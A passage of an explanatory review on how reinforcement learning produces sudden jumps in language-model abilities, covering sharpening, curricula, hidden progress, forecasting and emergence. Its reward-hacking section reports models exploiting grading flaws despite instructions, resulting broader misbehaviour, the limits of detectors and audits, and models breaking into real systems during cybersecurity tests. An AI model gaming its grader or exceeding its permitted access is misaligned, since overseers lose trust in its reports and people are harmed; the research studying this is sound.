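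These runs show that the pattern occurs in more than one model and puzzle. The published settings list only one seed, so the runs provide little evidence about how much its timing varies. In the run on pattern-matching puzzles, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered them.

The bouncing task also shows how far the new skill extended:

| Test problems | Solved after training |
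|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| New combinations of practised skills | 60–70% |
| Special cases with perfectly repeating motion | Near zero |

The model did well on combinations it had never practised, such as a moving container with gravity. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a programmer can combine two simulations by merging their code, without inventing a new method. The repeating paths needed a different kind of insight, which training on ordinary bouncing didn't provide.

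### Does training add abilities or only sharpen them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do, which is often called *sharpening*. The best-known case for sharpening is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models with their *base models*, the same models before reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

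A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls to 50%. The model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer problems.

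Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

Because a model can guess the right number if it gets enough attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

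They also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two contest problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the limit came from the training method, not the size of the network.

Later work has found more sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing its most probable next word, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 random attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so it could already solve these problems some of the time. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They conclude that short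 training mainly brings out existing abilities, while longer training can add modest new ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further, arguing that this training lets a model solve essentially no problems that the base model couldn't already solve. In its test of a 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The fall is weak evidence by itself, because on a 30-problem test it would be a difference of one problem.

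The main evidence on the other side comes from longer training and less familiar tasks. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that base models don't reach even with extensive sampling. According to Sun and colleagues, this happened on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that the gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and performance then stagnated or began to fall.

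In DELTA, the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving nearly every puzzle. This looks like a counterexample to sharpening, but 128 failures on each of 100 puzzles are compatible with a success rate of around one in 4,000. The trained model's solution also used a standard idea from computer science, a machine that tracks partial matches, which the base model had already tried to use. The training may have taught the model to apply a familiar method correctly in an unfamiliar notation. That is a new ability in practice, but a smaller step than inventing the method.

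The dispute over whether a skill is new or sharpened depends partly on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A base model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so a skill can only be called "new" if the model doesn't succeed within a chosen number of attempts. A skill whose success rate rises from 0.5% to 95% counts as sharpened if the limit is 1,024 attempts, but could look new if the limit is 64. Pass@1 could jump steeply in either case, so evidence for sharpening isn't evidence against sudden jumps.

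### When training extends what a model can do

In most of these studies, nobody knows exactly what the base model learned from its training text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this weakness by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem was a short story, for example about animals in a zoo, and the researchers controlled how many operations it took to solve. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

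The model first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could then solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations when given 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulties and compared the results.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as the sharpening view predicts. On longer problems, pass@128 improved reliably when the model was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than it could already solve reliably. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which this training did not include. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard was much less effective.

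This could explain why other studies disagree. Yue and colleagues tested models on standard mathematics and programming problems, which the training text probably covers well. Sun and colleagues used puzzles that the training text didn't cover, and after their warm-up the model could occasionally solve them. The explanation is plausible, but the controlled models had only 100 million parameters and were trained only on this kind of arithmetic.

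The model also needed some relevant knowledge to build on. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could transfer its skills to stories with a different setting. Reinforcement learning failed when the new setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the earlier training data but worked at 1%, even though those examples contained only the simplest, two-operation problems.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary mathematics problems. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of its abilities. They then picked 20 problems near that limit, half of them just beyond it, and trained the model on a teacher's solutions before starting reinforcement learning. They did this three times, looking for the new limit each time.

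Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models could therefore learn to solve new problems with very few worked examples, but as in DELTA, they had outside help.

### How easy problems can unlock hard ones

Training on problems of widely varying difficulty can save developers from having to find the right difficulty by hand. Some problems will usually be just beyond what the model can do, and the model may progress from easy problems to hard ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* calls this an *implicit curriculum* and analyses when it works.

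Its mathematical model is a small network that has to carry out L instructions in order and earns a reward only if the final result is correct. The network already knows how to carry out each instruction. It has to learn which one to use at each step. If Δ measures its skill at a single step, the training signal from problems of length L is proportional to

Δᴸ(1 − Δ).

Long problems therefore provide almost no signal at first, and the second factor makes the signal fade as the network approaches perfection.

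Skill is also lower on longer problems because there are more instructions to choose from. If the network gives the correct instruction 36 times as much weight as each of the others, the correct one gets 90% of the total weight in a list of 5 instructions, 80% in a list of 10, and 27% in a list of 100.

If the training problems have 5 and 10 instructions, the network begins to succeed on the longer ones while it is still learning from the shorter ones, so learning moves smoothly from one length to the next. If they have 5 and 100, the network has to become almost perfect on the short problems before it makes any progress on the long ones. By then the short problems provide hardly any signal, so improvement is very slow. Success on the long problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

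The network improves slowly throughout this plateau, rather than staying stuck until a lucky success, but the improvement shows up only in problems it has already almost mastered. The network learns little from its few lucky successes on long problems, because it often reached the right result through mistakes that canceled out.

The same paper tested the theory by training two language models to multiply numbers. When the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on only three-digit or only four-digit multiplication, it passed 90% within 100 steps. When it was trained on only five-digit multiplication, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. A four-billion-parameter model learned five- and six-digit multiplication easily.

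When lengths were mixed, the results depended on the gaps between them, as the theory predicted. With small gaps, such as every length from three to nine digits, the models learned one length after another, and even the hardest reached a noticeable success rate. With large gaps, such as 4, 10 and 18 digits, progress stalled for a long time after the models learned the easiest length. Success on the hardest length stayed at zero throughout, so the experiments support the theory's account of plateaus better than its prediction of a jump.

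The theory also assumes that hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. But practice on Sun and colleagues' stepping stone didn't help, though it was at the right level of difficulty, because it involved the wrong skill.

### The "aha moment"

The most famous report of a sudden change in a language model's reasoning concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in 2025 by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first teaching it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek's researchers described an "aha moment" in which a partly trained version stopped partway through a solution to reconsider it. Many people took this as a sign that the model had discovered self-correction through trial and error.

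However, base models can already do this. Yue and colleagues examined correct answers from 2,048 attempts by a base model at very hard contest problems, and found long solutions in which the model reflected on its own work. They also cite three other 2025 studies suggesting that this behaviour comes from the base model. Reinforcement learning probably made self-correction more common rather than creating it.

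*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) measured one such change. A trained model wrote "Wait", a typical sign that it was about to reconsider, 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for its base model. This increase could easily look like a new behaviour to someone reading only a few answers.

The same paper tested how much of the improvement came from a small number of choices. It let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top choice of word wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. Most of the ability needed to solve these problems was evidently already in the base model. However, 4% of a 5,000-word answer is 200 choices, and the base model would be very unlikely to make all of them by itself.

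The "aha moment" is also weak evidence of a jump. An example of a model reconsidering its work shows that the behaviour occurred, but not how often it occurred earlier in training or how quickly it became more common. Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model also began checking its own work without anyone teaching it to, but its reward and answer length both increased steadily during that run.

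## Can developers see a jump coming?

A training curve can stay flat for two reasons. In a *memoryless wait*, such as random pressing on the two-button lock, nothing inside the agent changes before the first success, so developers can't tell from measuring the agent that success is near. *Hidden progress* is a gradual change that doesn't show up in the reported score, so a developer who measures the right thing can see the jump coming.

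### Hidden progress in parity learning

The clearest example comes from supervised learning. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on *sparse parity*. An input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of k of them. The network has to work out which k values matter. With 50 values and three relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible sets. A nearly correct set doesn't help, because the product of two relevant values and one irrelevant one matches the label only half the time.

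Networks of many designs stayed at chance for a long time and then quickly reached 100% accuracy. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that this jump doesn't come from a random search finally hitting on the right set, although it looks that way. About a tenth of random searches finish within a tenth of the average time, but none of a million training runs finished anywhere near the start. Runs that began from the same initial weights took similar amounts of time, even with different training examples. Wider networks also didn't speed up as they would have if they were running many searches in parallel.

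Instead, the networks were learning throughout the plateau. Even at the start, the average gradient is slightly different for the relevant inputs, so training gradually strengthens the right connections. The output stays close to useless until all of them are strong. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so if they all start equal, each one follows

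dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 3, the growth rate is w², which resembles the growth law for a rare action under a softmax policy. For long inputs, the simplified network's error rate is at least 49% for nearly all of its training time.

Barak and colleagues detected this progress with a simple measurement, the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This value grew steadily through the plateau and behaved differently when the network was training on noise.

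Every example in parity learning has a label, so every step provides some information about the answer, whereas the all-or-nothing reward in a sparse-reward task gives no such information to an agent that has never succeeded. The agent can therefore make hidden progress before its first success only if it has another source of learning, such as easier problems or partial credit. After the first successes, the success rate can reveal hidden progress. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is invisible on an axis that runs to 100%, but is easy to see on a logarithmic axis if the developer has recorded enough attempts.

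Later work explains why accuracy often hides gradual change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a network whose probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 45% on every question, while its accuracy stays at zero because one wrong answer is still slightly more probable each time. It also describes work by Nanda and colleagues on networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Measurements of the networks' internal structure can improve smoothly for a long time before their accuracy on new sums jumps. But researchers had to understand how a network does the calculation before they knew what to measure.

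Language-model developers have a simpler check, which is whether rewards vary within the groups of attempts that GRPO compares. *What Broke & Why* recommends checking this before giving up on a large model with flat accuracy. Groups with identical rewards provide no training signal, but if rewards vary within groups, the model may be improving before its accuracy rises. In the paper's example, average training reward rose from −0.96 to −0.25 in 23 steps, while accuracy on separate problems rose from 1.2% to 29.7%. Because both rose over the same period, these figures don't establish how much warning the reward provided.

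Developers can also check the training problems for large gaps in difficulty, which lead to plateaus according to the theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*.

### Counting successes before training

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested whether a jump can be predicted before reinforcement learning begins. They built a text game in which they controlled everything the model had learned beforehand.

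In the game, obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit from a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. The usual tool, say a key, works 80% of the time. In some games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, say a hammer, does. A failed attempt always produces the same message, whether the cause is bad luck or a changed rule. If rules change 5% of the time, the probability that the rule has changed after k failures is

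0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ).

The probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the player has only one try left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch, each on 9 million games by scripted players. Some of these players switched tools at sensible times, and the rest switched too late to matter. By changing the mix, the researchers could vary how often the correct switch after two failures appeared, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000.

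They then trained the models with a version of GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward for leaving the room in time. The main experiment covered seven levels of rarity, with ten starting models at each level and groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts. That made 210 runs, each with 102,400 attempts.

For each of nine rules, the researchers measured how often each model switched. They counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points, which is a low threshold. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned no rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some.

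The runs that learned all nine rules had picked up a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching tools on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

When the switch was most common, 21 of 30 runs learned it, meaning they learned more than half of the rules. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions. In those 90 runs, training reduced the switch's frequency by a quarter to a half because the usual tool kept earning rewards.

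#### The expected number of successful groups

The forecast uses D, the expected number of successful groups in a run, which the researchers could calculate from the starting model. If one attempt at a problem has probability q of switching at the right moment and winning, then a group of N attempts has probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ of containing at least one such win. D is the sum of these probabilities over all the groups in the run.

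With D at about 10, one run in ten learned the switch. About 35 successful groups gave even odds, and about 80 gave a nine-in-ten chance. The curve that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted is approximately

P(run learns the switch) = 1 − exp(−(D/45)^1.5).

A single lucky success was not enough. If it had been, the probability would be about 1 − exp(−D), and a run would need only 0.7 expected successful groups for even odds. But nine runs in ten failed with ten expected, even though the chance of getting none at the starting success rate is about 1 in 20,000. Most failed runs in that range must have had some successes, but probably too few to outweigh the much more frequent rewards for using the usual tool.

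#### Tests of budget, repetition and restarts

Further experiments changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change | Runs that learned the switch |
|---|---|
| Same number of attempts, in groups of 4, 16 or 256 | 9, 9 and 1 of 10 |
| 400 problems, each seen once or eight times | 1 and 10 of 10 |
| Switch in 1 of 232 decisions, with the usual budget | 0 of 30 |
| The same switch, with four or eight times the budget | 15 of 20 |
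| Same number of groups, with each problem seen 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times | 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 of 10 |
| Same budget, split into 1, 2, 4 or 8 runs from the starting model | 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 |

Large groups did worse because a second win in the same group adds little. Repeating a problem helps because it creates another group, which might contain a win. Extra training steps don't explain the benefit. When 1,600 problems were spread over four times as many steps without repeating any, six of ten runs learned the switch, the same as before.

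The count predicted 15.1 successes in the test with a larger budget, and 15 occurred. But the researchers fitted their curve to 400 runs, apparently including the ones in this test, so the 15.1 is not purely a forecast. The curve also implies that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the usual budget for even odds of success, but nobody has tested this.

Repetition helped more than the number of attempts alone predicted, because practicing a problem raised the model's chance of solving it. After 100 steps, the chance of success had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times and about 2.5-fold on problems it hadn't seen.

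The restarts help distinguish hidden progress from a memoryless wait. In a memoryless wait, eight short runs have the same chance of a first success as one run eight times as long. Here, splitting the budget cut successes from nine to three, so the longer runs must have been building on earlier progress. But runs that had already failed showed no sign of a head start. When the researchers continued 30 of them, 21 learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 fresh runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

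The researchers also tried twelve changes to the training method, including different learning rates and models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. In every case, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts or distinct problems. But the number of successful groups required varied, and a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser (the rule for updating the network) raised it two- to threefold. They could predict the number required for a new method that fell between those they had tested, but not for one outside that range.

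These results come from an artificial game, very small models and one family of algorithms. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. It won only 60% of the games in which no rule had changed, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they couldn't run the same experiment on it. The figure of 35 is therefore not a general constant. Developers would have to run some training experiments to find the threshold before they could use this kind of forecast.

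The developer would also need to estimate q for a behaviour that the model almost never produces. The researchers could calculate q from the model's probabilities because they knew exactly which action was right. For a long computer program or mathematical proof, many answers can be right, and a developer may have to sample millions of attempts to see one success.

### Smooth curves for large training runs

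Developers can predict average scores much more easily. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how language models improve during reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics. They fitted the S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ),

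where C is the computation spent so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The score was the average success rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

For a model with eight billion parameters, a curve fitted to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely matched the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 45,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that these forecasts are highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the computation used for the fit. They are less reliable for coding and planning, where training is noisier.

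These forecasts assume that the training method stays the same. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of curve to average scores across six mathematics benchmarks. They added an offset because performance sometimes changed abruptly when training switched from imitation to reinforcement learning.

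#### Fitting a curve during a plateau

A sigmoid is much less useful early in a run. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable. If a run had still produced no successes by then, there would be nothing to fit.

The formula itself has a similar problem. When C is far below M, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C/M)ᴮ, so a low ceiling that the model approaches early can look the same as a high ceiling that it approaches late. Suppose two runs start from zero with B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 10% and reaches half of it after 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half of it after 3,000 hours. After 100 hours, both score about 0.1%, and no realistic amount of data from those hours would separate them. After 10,000 hours, the first scores about 10% and the second about 83%.

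#### What the average hides

Individual abilities can jump even when the average improves smoothly. Suppose each of the 1,000 test problems goes from never solved to always solved at a different time. If the share that has jumped after computation C is 1/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ), the average follows the sigmoid exactly, with R₀ = 0 and A = 1. Each jump raises the average by only 0.1 percentage points. Gradual improvement on every problem could produce the same curve, so the fit provides no evidence either way.

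Average scores can hide gains and losses on individual problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can widen the gap between success rates on different problems, which would explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. *RLoop* (2025) compared checkpoints saved during a model's training and found that the model kept learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve others. The overall score stayed flat when the two rates were about equal. In experiments from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, models learned to solve some problems they had initially failed 256 times in a row, but lost the ability to solve others.

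These studies don't establish how quickly the success rate on each problem changed. A developer could track this during training with little extra work, since GRPO already grades several attempts at each problem. But the success rate wouldn't show how the model was solving the problem.

### When the rare behaviour exploits the grading

*Reward hacking* means earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of by doing the intended task. For example, a model might write a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. If the model rarely does this at first, training can amplify the exploit just as it can amplify a rare correct solution. The score then rises as if the model had improved at the task.

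In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how the effects of a flawed reward depend on an agent's abilities. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and also measured a "true" reward that reflected what they wanted. They trained networks of different sizes on the flawed rewards, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

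For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly at a certain size as the agents' behaviour changed. In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten journeys, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks let a car from a side road merge onto the highway. Larger ones kept it waiting on the side road, which raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could go faster.

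The four abrupt changes show that a trend among smaller models can be a poor guide to larger ones, which is the main warning Pan and colleagues draw from them. Because the changes are jumps on a scaling curve, they don't show that any single agent changed suddenly during training.

Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors, which compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. A useful detector should give bad agents higher suspicion scores than good ones. Each of the detectors they highlight did this less than 60% of the time on at least one task, compared with 50% for random guessing. The tests included only 10 to 23 agents per task, so these figures are rough.

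#### Reward hacking in language models

The best-known study of this problem in language models is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues), which Anthropic published in late 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the study's design and repeat the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

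Anthropic's researchers first told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on artificial documents such as invented news articles. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on vulnerable programming tasks from the company's own training environments. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, while training on the documents alone had no such effect.

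Golechha and colleagues used two Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion). They chose programming problems so hard that a much stronger model solved only about 5% of them, and they left three known flaws in the grading. In one experiment, the instructions described how to exploit these flaws and told the model not to do so. All four models learned to exploit them anyway under most training settings.

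In another experiment, the models learned of the exploits only from about 70,000 artificial documents. Before reinforcement learning, they used the exploits very rarely, while the original models never did. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. When a configuration mistake combined the documents with the instructions, all four models learned to cheat.

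These results fit the idea that a model needs enough early successes for training to amplify. The researchers also had to encourage more exploration, partly with larger groups, before the document-trained models learned to cheat. But since the models had been told about the exploits, the experiments are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how a model discovers it.

The effect on other behaviour was weaker than in Anthropic's study. In the four document-only runs that learned to cheat, the average rate of bad behaviour across several tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a single test, on which one model behaved badly 65% of the time.

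In some long runs, the model also learned to cheat, saw its reward collapse to near zero, and then learned to cheat again, more reliably. The researchers don't know why. A period without cheating is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

#### Forecasting a known exploit

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) tried to predict when cheating would become dominant, which they defined as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts used an exploit. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and two known flaws in the grading.

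The starting rate of cheating wasn't enough to predict the timing, because some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. Runs with identical settings also reached it at different times, so Deng and colleagues predicted a range of dates instead of a single one.

The simulator tracks the probability that an attempt at each training problem produces a correct answer, an exploit or anything else. At each step it draws a random set of attempts and adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems, according to patterns learned from real runs. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the typical date for eight unseen training plans on the larger model with an error of about 11%, compared with about 24% for estimates from five actual runs of each plan.

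Deng and colleagues used the simulator to find better orders for training on the same problems. The best orders nearly doubled the training time before cheating took over. Cheating took over sooner when training started with easy problems or when the model made more attempts per problem. The effect of more attempts does not necessarily contradict the poor results for large groups in the key-and-hammer game. Those groups shared a fixed total number of attempts, while more attempts per problem can also mean more attempts overall.

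### Exploits that nobody is looking for

SimHack works because its developers already had a program that recognised the exploits. The other forecasts also depend on what developers know in advance:

| Method | What developers need beforehand | What it can detect if the behaviour is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Count of successful groups | The behaviour, its starting success rate and some earlier runs | Nothing |
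| SimHack | A detector for the exploit and some earlier runs | Nothing |
| Sigmoid curve | Early scores from the same run | A departure from the expected score, but not its cause |
| Changes in weights, or varied rewards within groups | Access to the training run | That the model is learning something |
| Comparison with a trusted agent | An agent known to behave acceptably | Unusual behaviour, unreliably |
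| Audits of rewarded answers | A reliable way to judge correctness | Exploits that are already fairly common |

The forecasts that best predicted the timing or probability of a jump are useless for predicting an exploit that developers don't know about. The general measurements still work, but they don't show whether the agent has learned a new skill or a new way to cheat.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that better record-keeping can't remove this limit. Two situations can have the same model, problems and automatic grader, but in one every answer the grader accepts is correct, while in the other some are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and produces the same records. An alarm based only on those records must therefore go off equally often in both, even if the records include every answer, reward and gradient.

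The proof doesn't apply to a person who reads the answers and knows what a correct one looks like, because that person adds information the grader didn't have. Moya and colleagues call such a check an *audit*. They tested audits on a small language model with a grader that checked only part of each answer. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the model, 95.2% were correct. They had taught the model to cheat before reinforcement learning, so this experiment tests whether audits reduce common cheating, not whether they catch a rare exploit early.

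Audits are much less likely to catch an exploit while it is rare. If 1% of accepted answers are exploits, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in a million is an exploit, the sample would need about three million answers to have the same chance. By the time an exploit is common enough to find in a small sample, there may be little time left before it becomes dominant. In the two-action softmax example with a learning rate of 0.1, a behaviour takes about 9,000 attempts to rise from 0.1% to 1%, but only about 1,200 more to reach 90%.

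Audits after training can also miss serious problems. In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It acknowledged that its checks before release hadn't warned it of misbehaviour this severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, 2026). It has since added tests for those behaviours, which it could design only because it now knew what to look for.

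## Is discovery a different mechanism from emergence with scale?

If larger models gain new abilities only because they find rewarded behaviour more often during reinforcement learning, then emergence with scale is the same mechanism as discovery, plotted against model size instead of training time. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how much of the reported emergence is real, which researchers have disputed since 2023.

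### The dispute over emergence

Wei and colleagues' examples of emergence include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also helped only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers only at around 100 billion parameters. The threshold for the same task could vary between models, though. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA didn't until 68 billion.

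Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives credit only if all five are right, so the expected score is q⁵. As q rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the exact-match score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

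To connect this with model size, they assume that the error in predicting each token shrinks smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability of getting one token right is then

q(N) = exp(−(c/N)ᵃ),

where c and a are positive constants, and the probability of getting all L tokens right is q(N)ᴸ. For long answers, this curve stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

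Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they scored each answer by how many changes it would take to correct it. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option is the most probable one and none otherwise. They also made image-processing networks show "emergence" by choosing a harsh enough metric.

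The 92% figure describes where people have reported emergence. It doesn't show that every case would vanish under another metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could check that only for models whose answers they could obtain. Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answer as they grew, even while their headline scores stayed flat. But Wei and colleagues thought strict scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because it doesn't account for why the quality of intermediate reasoning steps suddenly rises above chance.

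Later work focused on differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one network at each size could see either a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

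The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring hadn't caused it. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models. They made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version, reset the last layers of each with a different random seed, and trained them on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format.

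These results partly support both sides of the dispute. A network either has the skill or lacks it, as believers in emergence say, but the size at which the skill first appears in a single series of runs may be due to chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats an emergence claim as stronger if it holds for a different metric, subset of questions and prompt, and survives a check of the mechanism inside the network.

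### Does the metric objection apply to discovery?

In most emergence research, the metric plays no part in training. A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers score it afterwards. In reinforcement learning, an all-or-nothing reward can be both the measure of the agent's performance and the signal it learns from. Replacing that reward changes what the agent learns, as it did in the DELTA experiment, while re-scoring a finished run changes only how its results are plotted.

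In the two-action softmax model, the jump remains even if we plot the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Log-odds are a natural choice because they make small early gains visible. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes up about as much space as a rise from 33% to 50%. But the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 250 times as high at p = 50% as at p = 0.1%, so the curve is nearly flat for a long time and then steep.

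Whether plotting log-odds removes the jump depends on the update rule. In the GRPO version of that model, the log-odds rise about 16 times as fast at a 50% success rate as at 0.1%, so the log-odds axis softens the jump but doesn't remove it. With natural gradients, the jump becomes a straight line. During a memoryless wait, there is no gradual progress, so no choice of axis could reveal any.

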